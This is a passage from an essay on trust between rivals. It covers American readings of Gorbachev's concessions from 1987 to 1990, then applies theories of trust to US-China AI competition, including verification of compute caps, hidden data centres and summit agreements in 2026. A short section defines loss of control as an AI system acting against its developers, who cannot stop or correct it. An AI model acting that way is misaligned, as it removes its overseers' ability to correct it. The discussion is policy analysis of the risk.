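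The timing is also a difficulty. Shultz and Matlock both wrote later that Gorbachev's actions by the end of 1987 did not yet amount to fundamental reform, but the two governments had already signed the INF Treaty. Its terms were close to what Reagan had proposed in 1981 and it provided for inspectors, so Washington did not need much trust to sign. The reforms may have helped more in the Senate, which approved the treaty 93 to 5 in May 1988.

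Kydd's theory does better here. Yarhi-Milo identifies Soviet acceptance of the American terms as a major reason Reagan and Shultz began to reconsider Soviet intentions during 1987. But Reagan was also impressed by gestures that an expansionist government could easily have made. He had given Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and when some of them received exit permits, he felt he was seeing "real deeds from Moscow".

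The treaty did not reassure Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary until November 1987. He wrote in 1990 that it was exactly what Reagan had sought for seven years, and that neither the treaty nor the retreat from Afghanistan meant that Moscow had given up its "long-term aggressive designs". He had spent much less time with Soviet leaders than Reagan or Shultz had, which fits Wheeler's theory. But he was also more hawkish than either of them to begin with, and he treated Gorbachev's commitment to communism as the best guide to Gorbachev's aims. Because he differed from them in all three ways, we cannot tell from his case which difference mattered.

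The American public had seen Gorbachev only on television, yet crowds cheered him in Washington that December. Their warmth suggests that people could come to think better of him without meeting him, though television also provides the kind of vivid information Yarhi-Milo describes.

### Afghanistan and the end of the "evil empire", 1988

In September 1987, Shevardnadze told Shultz privately that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan within a year. Shultz believed him. Robert Gates, the deputy director of the CIA, did not expect a withdrawal, and later recalled losing a $25 bet on the question to a State Department official. Shultz's response is probably the best American evidence for trust between individuals in these years, because he accepted the promise before the Soviets had acted on it. Gorbachev confirmed the decision publicly in February 1988, and the last Soviet soldiers left a year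 later.

The Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan mattered to American officials because of what it implied about Eastern Europe. Shultz explained that leaving would breach the Brezhnev Doctrine's principle of never letting a communist country go.

In late May 1988, just before Reagan visited Moscow, the Communist Party published proposals for contested elections with secret ballots, limited terms of office and an independent judiciary. Matlock, by then the ambassador in Moscow, told Reagan that the Soviet Union would never be the same. Days later Reagan said that the "evil empire" belonged to another era. Yarhi-Milo concludes that the withdrawal and the proposed reforms together persuaded Reagan and Shultz that Soviet intentions had changed.

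Reagan gave much of the credit to his talks with Gorbachev, whom he now called a friend. The timing only partly supports this, because he had come home from Geneva and Reykjavik still thinking the Soviet Union was expansionist. But his two explanations, the talks and the evidence of 1988, are compatible. He may have believed the evidence more readily because he already liked Gorbachev, who supplied it, as Wheeler would expect.

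Haas (2007), in *The United States and the End of the Cold War*, compared when leaders of both the Reagan and Bush administrations changed their minds with when Soviet power, foreign policy and domestic politics changed. The timing of the domestic political changes matched best. American leaders concluded that the Cold War was ending once they believed that Gorbachev held core liberal values and that liberal institutions would probably protect those values. Haas's findings support McManus and her co-authors' account of what persuaded Americans, but place the decisive reforms later than the releases of 1986 and 1987.

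### A large promise and a new president

On 7 December 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 men, about a tenth of the total, within two years. It would also withdraw 50,000 men and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with assault-landing and river-crossing units. An army needs such units much more for attack than for defence, so the choice to withdraw them was as informative about Soviet intentions as the size of the cuts.

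According to Kydd's theory, the speech announcing Soviet military cuts should have changed American opinion a good deal. Yet Yarhi-Milo finds that American estimates of Soviet military strength changed only in late 1989, after the promised cuts had begun.

Outsiders also did not know the true cost of Soviet defence, so they could not judge how large the concession was or respond in proportion. According to Brooks and Wohlforth, the Politburo discussed publishing the figure to head off criticism at home, but Gorbachev refused, arguing that the cuts would then look absurdly small.

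Bush became president on 20 January 1989. Two days later Scowcroft said on television that the Cold War was not over. In February Bush ordered a review of policy towards the Soviet Union, which produced few new ideas. In April Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, predicted publicly that Gorbachev would fail and that someone more hostile would replace him. Bush announced in May that he wanted to move "beyond containment", but listed further steps that Moscow should take first.

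Bush led the same government that had received Gorbachev's signals under Reagan, and Reagan had been convinced. Bush had even met Gorbachev before Reagan did, in March 1985, when he went to Moscow for a funeral and delivered the letter inviting Gorbachev to a summit. Wheeler's theory can explain Bush's pause, since he had taken part in none of the long private conversations. But Bush had begun to change course before his first summit with Gorbachev, in December 1989. At the end of May he proposed large cuts in American and Soviet troops in Europe, and in the autumn he said the world would be a better place if Gorbachev's reforms succeeded.

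Bush's pause need not mean that he distrusted the Soviet Union. In the game used earlier, suppose he put the chance that it was a security seeker at 70 per cent. Cooperating at once would be worth 1.1 to him on average. If waiting a few months would show him for certain which type he faced, he could get 2 by cooperating with a security seeker and 0 by refusing to cooperate with an expansionist, an average of 1.4. Waiting would be the better choice unless the delay itself lowered his payoff by more than 0.3. Bush had this reason to wait because he could see during 1989 whether the tanks were leaving, while Reagan had no such cuts to observe.

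The weak point in this defence of Bush is its assumption that Gorbachev would still be in power and still making offers when the wait ended. Some of Bush's own officials doubted this. If Cheney was right that a hostile successor was likely, the United States had good reason to secure binding treaties quickly, but also good reason not to disarm. The review shows above all that Soviet signals convinced many officials that Gorbachev was sincere but left them unsure whether he would last.

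Scowcroft's suspicion that Gorbachev wanted to divide the Western alliance was also partly correct. Brooks and Wohlforth find that Soviet strategists hoped retreat would make the states opposing them less united, and that until 1989 they aimed to break up both alliances. Gorbachev could sincerely want to end the arms race and also want NATO to dissolve.

### Eastern Europe, 1989

Polish voters overwhelmingly rejected the Communist Party in June 1989, Hungary opened its border with Austria in September, and East Germans crossed the Berlin Wall on 9 November. Soviet commanders had more than 300,000 soldiers in East Germany and kept them in their barracks. This restraint was by far the largest Soviet concession up to that point, and American opinion shifted with it.

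Bush and Gorbachev met at Malta on 2 and 3 December 1989. *The Christmas Gift That Keeps Giving* (American Diplomacy, 2024), by an American diplomat who was there, reports that the Soviet side promised not to intervene in Eastern Europe and the American side promised not to "take advantage" of its restraint. Bush repeated the commitments in a letter. These were only words, but both governments had already been behaving this way for months, and Bush had refused to celebrate the fall of the Berlin Wall in a way that might embarrass Gorbachev.

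Violence broke out in Romania two weeks later, as its dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, tried to hold on to power. On 24 December Bush's secretary of state, James Baker, said that the United States would not object if Soviet forces went in to help the Romanian opposition, but Moscow declined. Baker could hardly have said this if he still believed that Soviet troops would stay wherever they went. Soviet weakness may have made it easier for him to say, because a Soviet army in Bucharest no longer threatened Western Europe.

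### Old agreements or new terms?

In 1990 the four wartime allies and the two German states settled the dispute over a united Germany, which negotiators had failed to resolve since Stalin's note of 1952. Gorbachev at first rejected a united Germany in NATO. At the White House on 31 May he accepted that Germans could choose their own alliance, to the visible dismay of some of his advisers. In July he agreed the details with the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl. Soviet troops would leave by the end of 1994, Germany would limit its army to 370,000 men, and no foreign troops or nuclear weapons would move into the former East Germany. Germany promised Moscow about 15 billion marks in payments and credit.

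This agreement counts against Larson's theory. In 1990 Moscow accepted the Western conditions it had refused in 1952: free elections and a German government free to join the West. Soviet leaders had to change what they were willing to accept, so mistrust had not been keeping the two sides from terms they already shared. Moscow's position also changed in the talks on reducing armies in Central Europe, which had dragged on in Vienna from 1973 to early 1989 while it refused to cut more than NATO did. Once it agreed to equal ceilings, which meant far larger Soviet cuts, negotiators finished a treaty in about twenty months.

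The INF Treaty is the best case for Larson's theory, since the American proposal had been available for six years, but the Soviet side still made most of the concessions. Larson could reply that the Soviets had demanded so much because they feared the West, and that Gorbachev accepted less because he feared it less. Chernyaev's statement that nobody would attack the Soviet Union supports this reply. But it implies that the misperception was mainly Soviet, while much of her earlier evidence concerns American leaders who dismissed Soviet offers.

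Gorbachev's acceptance of a united Germany in NATO also depended partly on reassurance. Baker had told him in February 1990 that NATO's jurisdiction would not move "one inch" eastwards, but the final treaty restricted only foreign forces in the former East Germany. Russian governments have since accused the West of breaking its word, while Western governments answer that they signed no promise about new members. Either way, Gorbachev accepted oral assurances on a very important matter without getting them written into the treaty. He may have done so because he trusted Western leaders or because he had too little power to insist.

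American confidence in Gorbachev also survived serious bad news. After Pasechnik revealed the Soviet germ weapons programme, the American and British governments raised it with Moscow privately and went on negotiating. In January 1991 Soviet troops killed fourteen civilians in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital. Bush protested but did not break off relations, and in July he signed a treaty cutting strategic weapons. If American trust had depended only on the evidence, these episodes should have damaged it more. Bush may have believed that Gorbachev was not fully in control. He also wanted Soviet support against Iraq, which had invaded Kuwait, and he had little reason to fear an attack from a state that was falling apart.

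### Did decline force the retreat?

Brooks and Wohlforth trace the Soviet retreat to slowing economic growth. Growth rates had been falling since 1960 and fell sharply in the mid-1970s. In the ten years before Gorbachev took office, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster, and this estimate probably understates the gap. Defence took 15 to 20 per cent of Soviet output, at least four times the American share. Moscow also sent fuel and raw materials to its East European allies and received poor-quality goods in return. In 1987 Soviet factories made 51,000 personal computers and American factories made nearly 8.7 million, a gap that worried Soviet generals who expected the next generation of weapons to depend on electronics.

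Other great powers have declined without retreating as fast as the Soviet Union did. Brooks and Wohlforth attribute the difference to its unusual position. It measured itself against a single rival, which was already richer and had all the other leading economies as allies. They argue that as the Soviet Union fell further behind, it could not keep up its challenge for long.

The timing of Soviet decisions supports their account well. Gorbachev began by raising military spending, escalating the war in Afghanistan and sending more arms to Soviet clients. His attempt to speed up the economy failed, and the budget deficit rose from 2.4 per cent of output in 1986 to 8.8 per cent in 1988. They date his truly radical foreign policy from 1988. Wohlforth, writing separately, adds that cost had already made Soviet leaders reluctant to use force during the Polish crisis of 1980–81, so their restraint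 in 1989 is not surprising.

Accounts differ on whether Western pressure hastened the end of the Cold War. *Reagan, Bush, and Gorbachev* contrasts the views of Peter Schweizer and Raymond Garthoff, a former State Department official. Schweizer credits the Reagan administration's campaign with the Soviet collapse, while Garthoff thinks the pressure prolonged the Cold War. If Garthoff is right, the material burden on the Soviet Union helped end the conflict despite American policy.

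Soviet decline explains the troop cuts better than it explains some other concessions. Releasing Sakharov and holding contested elections saved no money, and the elections threatened the party's hold on power. Gorbachev made his main concessions on medium-range missiles in 1987, before the crisis that Brooks and Wohlforth emphasise. They can point out that he had told the Politburo in October 1986 that the country was "already at the limit of our capabilities" and would lose another round of the arms race. That explains why he wanted an agreement, but not fully why he accepted American terms and American inspectors.

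Brooks and Wohlforth's comparison with Poland also has a gap. In 1981 Moscow did not send its army, but it pressed Polish communists to crush the opposition themselves, and they imposed martial law. In 1989 Gorbachev let communist parties lose power even though local repression would have cost the Soviet budget little. English, in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, objects that Brooks and Wohlforth neglect the "new thinkers" around Gorbachev, and his objection is strongest for decisions like this one. Brooks and Wohlforth do not deny that ideas mattered, but they argue that Soviet leaders adopted new ideas largely because the old policy had become too expensive.

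### Can a concession made from weakness reveal motives?

If an exhausted government retreats, a rival may reasonably suspect that it will advance again once it recovers. The retreat is still evidence that the government seeks security rather than expansion, as long as a security seeker would be more likely than an expansionist to retreat in the same position.

Suppose the United States puts the chance that its rival is a security seeker at one third. If the rival is strong, a security seeker might make a large troop cut 60 per cent of the time and an expansionist 10 per cent. The cut should then raise American trust to 75 per cent. If the rival is nearly bankrupt, a security seeker might make the cut 90 per cent of the time, but an expansionist would make it 60 per cent of the time to save money. The same cut should then raise trust only to 43 per cent.

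A state's weakness therefore makes its signals less informative but not worthless, and it affects some signals more than others. An expansionist state that needed a rest would choose concessions that saved money and could be reversed, such as demobilising troops it could later call up again. It would have much less reason to hold free elections, or to give up the territory from which it had threatened Western Europe for forty years. By this measure, the West could learn more about Gorbachev from the events of 1989 than from the troop cuts, even though the Soviet economy was weaker by then.

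Brooks and Wohlforth also raise the possibility that changes in material conditions may alter what a state wants. If decline had made Soviet leaders prefer peace to expansion, Western leaders would have been right to conclude that the Soviet Union was a security seeker. But they would still have needed to ask how long that preference would outlast the weakness that caused it.

### What these years can decide

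Costly signals, including domestic ones, best explain why nearly every important American official thought better of Soviet intentions in 1990 than in 1985. Most changed their minds after Soviet actions rather than words, which counts against the view that no evidence could persuade a great power. But the record also counts against any theory in which American leaders weighed each Soviet act by its cost. Reagan took exit permits seriously, the armed forces gave little weight in their estimates to the Soviet promise to cut half a million troops, and Bush reassessed evidence that had already persuaded Reagan. Meetings help explain why Reagan and Shultz changed their minds sooner than others.

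On the Soviet side, decline best explains why leaders wanted to retreat, and Gorbachev's beliefs are needed to explain how far they went. Nobody can say whether he would have gone as far with a healthy economy, or whether his colleagues would have done so with the same bad one. Growing weakness, new ideas, reforms and summits all came within five years, so historians cannot isolate the effect of any one of them.

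Above all, the concessions were lopsided. The United States gave up some missiles and promised restraint, while the Soviet Union gave up an alliance and much of its army. These years show how American leaders came to trust a rival that was disarming and retreating. They offer little evidence about whether two states that both stayed strong could have learned to trust each other, because by 1990 the United States had less and less need to trust the Soviet Union.

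## How does the US–China rivalry over AI differ from the US–Soviet one?

The Soviet Union was retreating by the time American leaders came to trust it, whereas China is not retreating, and its competition with the United States includes building artificial intelligence (AI). Developers train an AI model by running vast amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips. The finished model is software, and the same model can write a company's emails, help to design a drug or search a rival's computer networks for weaknesses.

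Theorists of the Soviet case could assume that governments owned the weapons, that satellites could count them, and that last year's count was still roughly right. None of these assumptions holds for AI, but some other differences should make trust easier or less necessary.

### What inspectors would see

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states go on arming when an agreed limit would save both sides money. They argue that inspection thorough enough to catch cheating can also make the inspected state easier to attack. If state A's inspectors could see everything in state B, A would detect cheating at once and respond, so it wouldn't need to trust B's motives. But the inspectors would also learn things that A could use against B. A deal is therefore possible only if some level of inspection would make B expect to be caught cheating without making B much easier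 to attack.

In Iraq in the 1990s, the security office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it would have helped his enemies reach him. The Reagan administration proposed inspecting any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept the same terms. The INF Treaty became possible after American officials suggested limiting inspectors' access to a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type but reveal little about other missiles.

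AI makes this trade-off worse. A Soviet inspector could not take an American missile home, but a trained model is a file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file has the model.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armies and businesses use each technology. Long-range missiles are easy to recognise and have few uses, so the superpowers could limit them. Nuclear fuel plants look much the same whether their purpose is peaceful or military, but they are separate from other activities, so states let inspectors in without exposing the rest of their defences.

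Anti-satellite weapons were hard to tell apart from civilian technology and hard to inspect without exposing military secrets. When the Carter administration sought a ban in 1978, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States regarded as civilian. Telling civilian from military uses would have required inspections, but the Reagan administration warned in a 1984 report that these could reveal too much about other American systems. The superpowers never agreed on a ban.

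Vaynman and Volpe expect limits on which AI systems states possess to fail. Inspectors would need access to a system's inner workings to tell whether it was military, and that access could expose many other forces and products. They suggest limiting how states use AI instead, though governments could then respond only after the harm was done.

Kydd's theory of costly signals is also harder to apply when software can be hidden. If one country cannot tell whether the other has kept a limit on its models, a trial of that limit will not change how much it trusts the other.

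### Counting chips instead of models

Vaynman and Volpe treat AI as a single technology, but training the largest models requires buildings full of chips, which are easier to find than software. Most proposals for verifying compliance with AI agreements therefore focus on computing power.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious work. Even then, they expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons. Watching a data centre from outside is of little use, because it can show that the centre exists but not what its chips are computing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the report, says an ideal scheme would prove compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets.

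*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent checks: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and intelligence work. The intercepting device would do a similar job to the INF sensor, since it could check a computation against the owner's declaration without showing inspectors the model. Baker and colleagues warn that a cheat could probably get around the technical checks until researchers improve them substantially. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous.

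All these checks apply to data centres that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that finding hidden ones is the hardest part. The table gives the size of data centres in H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

| Chips | Power | Visible signs | Operations in 100 days |
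|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment unusually large for the building | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 3.5 × 10²³ |

In the analysis Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, an automated search of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government trying to hide chips might conceal 10,000 or more. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips made so far may have no traceable owner.

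Whether hidden chips matter depends on the limit. The proposals surveyed would cap a training run at anything from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. To break the highest cap in 100 days, a cheat would need about 290,000 chips, which would be hard to hide unless engineers could spread the work over many small sites. A thousand chips could break the lowest cap in about a month. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that scientists in small secret data centres could develop better training methods, which inspectors of declared sites would never see. Like the Soviet germ weapons programme, a small hidden cluster would be harder to detect than a missile silo.

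If rivals trust none of the monitoring, *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests a last resort in which each side switches off its chips and lets the other's inspectors confirm that they have no power. Inspectors can learn few secrets from an unplugged chip, so this avoids most of the trade-off. The owner also loses all the income from those chips, which would make the shutdown a strong signal in Kydd's sense, though the owner could reverse it by expelling the inspectors and restoring the power.

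### Companies build the models

In the Cold War, American companies built missiles to government order, whereas AI companies choose for themselves what to develop, sell it to the public and raise their own money. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, attended two of the meetings between Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in 2026.

This is a problem for Wheeler's theory, because a bond between two presidents does not include the people who decide when to train the next model. Xi could believe that Trump sincerely wanted restraint and still doubt that he could deliver it. VOA, the American broadcaster, also reported in November 2026 that Trump had said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Baker and colleagues note that leading AI companies have sometimes fallen short of their own safety commitments and some have reportedly suppressed whistleblowers.

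Beijing has more power over its companies than Washington has over American ones, so Xi may be better able to keep a promise. But that power also gives Washington reason to treat any Chinese laboratory as an arm of the state.

Technology companies can also increase mistrust because, like the leaders Larson describes, they can gain from having a foreign enemy. American technology lobbyists have told Congress that strict safety rules would let China take the lead. Baker and colleagues note that legislators in both countries seem to have drawn back from stricter rules for fear of falling behind.

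Private ownership helps verification in one way, because many employees know what a laboratory is doing and some could report a breach. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, though their success depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are. An engineer in California takes a much smaller risk by speaking out than one in Beijing, so China would probably learn more about the United States from whistleblowers than the United States would learn about China.

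### Chips tie the rivals together

The United States and the Soviet Union traded little, and neither needed the other to build its weapons. AI chips, by contrast, depend on a few companies. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Because there are so few factories, an inspectorate could start there and follow each new chip to the data centre, which is a more convenient starting point than nuclear inspectors ever had.

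The United States has used the same bottlenecks against China by restricting exports of its best chips, though it licenses some sales, such as Nvidia's H200. American officials describe the controls as a way to keep advanced technology from China's armed forces. Beijing can see them as an attempt to hold the whole country back, and they give China reason to build its own chip industry, which would be harder for outsiders to track. This fits the spiral model, except that in the usual example a state frightens its rival by buying weapons rather than by refusing to sell something.

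Trade also gives each side a reason to care about the relationship, as in Hardin's "encapsulated interest". Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that the aim was to "de-risk, not to decouple" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Each government can use the other's needs to threaten it, so much of the resulting restraint would rely on incentives.

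Chip sales could provide the small, adjustable trials that Kydd's theory requires and that cuts in weapons seldom allow. Washington might license 10,000 chips, check a year later that they were where the buyer said they were, and then license more or stop. Baker and colleagues argue that reliable checks on how buyers use chips could allow narrower controls than bans on whole countries. But the buyer must accept the checks, and if they relied on features built into American-designed chips, China would have to believe that the designer had not added a secret way in.

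Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory, is home to TSMC's main factories. The technology that might make an agreement easier to verify therefore depends on the island the two countries are most likely to fight over.

### Limits that go out of date

The superpowers took two and a half years to negotiate the first SALT accords, and the ABM Treaty lasted thirty years. AI developers improve their models within months, and as their methods improve they need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. Suppose the computing power needed for some dangerous ability halves every year. A project that would need 10,000 chips today would need 1,250 in three years, and satellites might not find a project that small. Negotiators would have to keep lowering any limit on computing power. Kydd's model leaves this problem out, because it keeps the relative value of the trial and the main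 treaty the same throughout.

Gestures of goodwill also lose their value. If B halts a large training run in January, A may be impressed, but by December B's ordinary models may be able to do everything the cancelled one could have done, so B will have given up very little. Rosato argued that a rival's intentions can change, and with AI the evidence of those intentions also goes out of date.

Larson's missed opportunities also become harder to identify, because the terms that suit both sides could change before diplomats finish a draft.

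Companies release several AI models a year, which could give governments more chances to test each other on small promises, such as a promise to report serious accidents. These tests may reveal little, though, since an expansionist government could easily keep such promises too.

### If the winner stays ahead

The United States and the Soviet Union could each tolerate being somewhat behind in missiles because neither could escape retaliation. Some people expect that a country with a large enough lead in AI could stay ahead permanently, because its systems would speed up its research.

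In the game used earlier, raising the value of exploitation from 2 to 3 meant that no trial worked if trust was below one sixth. If a lasting lead were worth 10 and the trial's payoffs stayed the same, no trial would work with trust below two fifths.

Inspection can also fail to deter cheating if the prize is large enough. Some invented numbers illustrate this in Coe and Vaynman's model. Suppose a year of secret work costs B 1 and has a 10 per cent chance of a breakthrough worth 50, so the work is worth 4 on average. Complying earns B a reward of 10, which it loses if A detects the work or if the work succeeds and becomes obvious. Inspectors need a one-in-three chance of detecting the work to deter B. If the breakthrough is worth 90, they need a 78 per cent chance. If it is worth 120, B will cheat even if A is certain to catch it. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state can gain only a little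 before its rival reacts. That assumption was reasonable for missiles, but it may not be for AI.

The prize could even change a state's type. A security seeker might take a momentary advantage out of fear if taking it would make the state safe for good and missing it would leave the state at its rival's mercy. Because preferences are fixed in Kydd's model, it offers no way to distinguish this state from one that wanted to dominate all along.

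Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives reason to doubt that the prize is so large. His work on earlier technological revolutions emphasises how widely a country adopts a technology more than who invents it. In Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, he says that China has a "diffusion deficit" in AI, meaning it is weaker at spreading the technology through its economy than at developing it. If factories and hospitals need years to adopt AI, being six months ahead with a new model is worth much less. The American monopoly on atomic bombs also ended after four years without giving the United States lasting control over the Soviet Union. Nobody knows whether AI will follow these precedents, and governments will act on how large they believe the prize is.

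### A danger to both sides

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of systems a thousand times more capable than people, according to VOA. A system that its developers could not control could harm both China and the United States, whatever either government intended.

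This changes what an expansionist state wants. In the game, it gets 2 from exploiting its rival and 1 from mutual restraint. Suppose that racing ahead carries some risk of losing control of AI, which is worth −10, and that mutual restraint carries no such risk. If the state puts the risk above about 8 per cent, it will prefer mutual restraint, and its rival could then rely on it without thinking better of its motives. But a government that puts the risk at 1 per cent would still race, and Trump has called the technology "almost completely good". Agreeing about the danger is therefore more important for the two governments than trusting each other.

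Accidental nuclear war was a similar danger. In the early 1960s American officials publicly described the coded locks they were putting on nuclear weapons, partly hoping that Moscow would fit its own, and in 1971 the two governments agreed to warn each other of nuclear accidents. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) studies how rivals share this kind of knowledge. Ding argues that because much of the skill behind some safety methods is hard to write down, a country can pass them on only if scientists from both sides work together closely, and that this work builds the trust they need to share them. None of the three main accounts of trust covers trust built by scientists working together.

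A method that makes an AI model follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful to an army, whereas a lock does not make a nuclear warhead more powerful. Each side could therefore fear that sharing AI safety research would strengthen the other. Cold War officials also understood what a nuclear accident would look like, but Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that there are still few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war.

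China's safety record in other industries is encouraging. In a profile by Schmidt Sciences, which funds his research, Ding describes the country's safety performance in civil aviation and nuclear power as remarkable. But those industries had decades to learn from accidents, which AI developers have not had.

### Is the Cold War the wrong comparison?

The political scientist Thomas Christensen argued in 2021 that the United States and China were not heading for a new Cold War, because they do not lead opposing alliance systems, are not fighting a worldwide ideological contest and belong to one global economy. Leffler has also warned against treating China as another Soviet Union. If they are right, one of Jervis's objections to the spiral explanation, that Soviet leaders wanted communism to spread, applies less to China. Even then, the United States and China would still have a real conflict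 of interest over Taiwan.

The two rivalries also differ in leadership. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval in a rival state, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible, because states that expected deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive checks. Gorbachev's rise fits this argument well. Xi has led China since 2012, so Washington has not had a comparable reason to reassess Beijing.

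These objections weaken some theories of trust more than others. Kydd's reasoning applies to any two states that are unsure of each other's motives, whatever they are competing over, though the numbers must change. Wheeler's and Larson's theories depend more on what happened between particular American and Soviet leaders. Neither theory includes a case in which private companies owned the most dangerous technology, or in which the rivals bought its parts from the same factories.

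## What does each account predict for US–China relations over AI?

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. Kydd's, Larson's and Wheeler's theories make different predictions about what these meetings can achieve, and some early evidence bears on those predictions.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials had held formal talks on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

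Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. He and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the leaders had also agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). (Xinhua is China's state news agency.)

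Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. At talks with Chinese officials the weekend before, American officials proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security. The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific Rim economies.

The table compares the two governments' accounts. The September entries come from a White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese release described in Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). The Chinese entry for November comes from Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

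| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | "Strategic stability" | "Strategic stability"; government talks on AI |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November; a communication channel for incidents | An AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round in November; a communication channel for incidents |
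| Shenzhen, November | Humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (Bessent, on television) | More coordination against AI safety risks; AI always under human control |

The US and Chinese texts from May use the same phrase with different meanings. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) finds that Washington presented the summit as a set of practical deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine for the whole relationship. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same problem with "peaceful coexistence" in 1972.

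The September texts match closely, except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. But Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

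The American and Chinese accounts differ most on Shenzhen. Bessent told the television channel CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Xinhua reported only Xi's general remark about human control. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the military understanding. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The 2024 pledge covered only nuclear weapons, but the White House put it in writing.

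In early December the fourth meeting of the year, at the G20 summit in Miami, had not yet taken place. The two armed forces had held talks in November on crisis communications and unsafe encounters at sea. They had still not finished an accident-prevention memorandum that Beijing had announced in September, partly because of disagreements inside the American government, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

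### How each side reads the other

The day after Xi's state visit ended, Trump told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead. He put the lead at a year or more and said he did not want to open up American technology, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. He recommends narrow talks combined with "maximum pressure" through export controls, the deterrence model's remedy.

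Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, sounded calmer on 1 December, when he said that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China" and that he thought Chinese officials understood this. His government had tightened its chip controls two weeks earlier. Colby may be assuming, as Dulles did in the 1950s, that a rival can see intentions that are obvious only in Washington.

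Many Chinese commentators see American interest in talks as a sign of weakness. Before the September summit, state media and other writers claimed that Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). They expected more controls and thought these would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

Chinese academics have been more hopeful. After the May summit, a centre for AI governance at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Before the summit, the centre had asked in *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) whether the two governments could get beyond a "procedural breakthrough" to practical work on risks.

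So Trump thinks China wants talks because it is behind, while Chinese commentators think America wants them because it is losing its lead. Neither explanation leaves much room for the possibility that the other side is worried about AI itself. These are public statements, though, and officials may think differently in private. Chinese state media write partly for a domestic audience, and Trump was speaking to American voters a few weeks before the midterm elections.

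### Is the AI race a trust problem?

Trust matters in a race only if each government would hold back if it were sure the other would too. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that this is true of a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They call the race a trust dilemma rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma because each side, like Rousseau's hunters, does best if both hold back.

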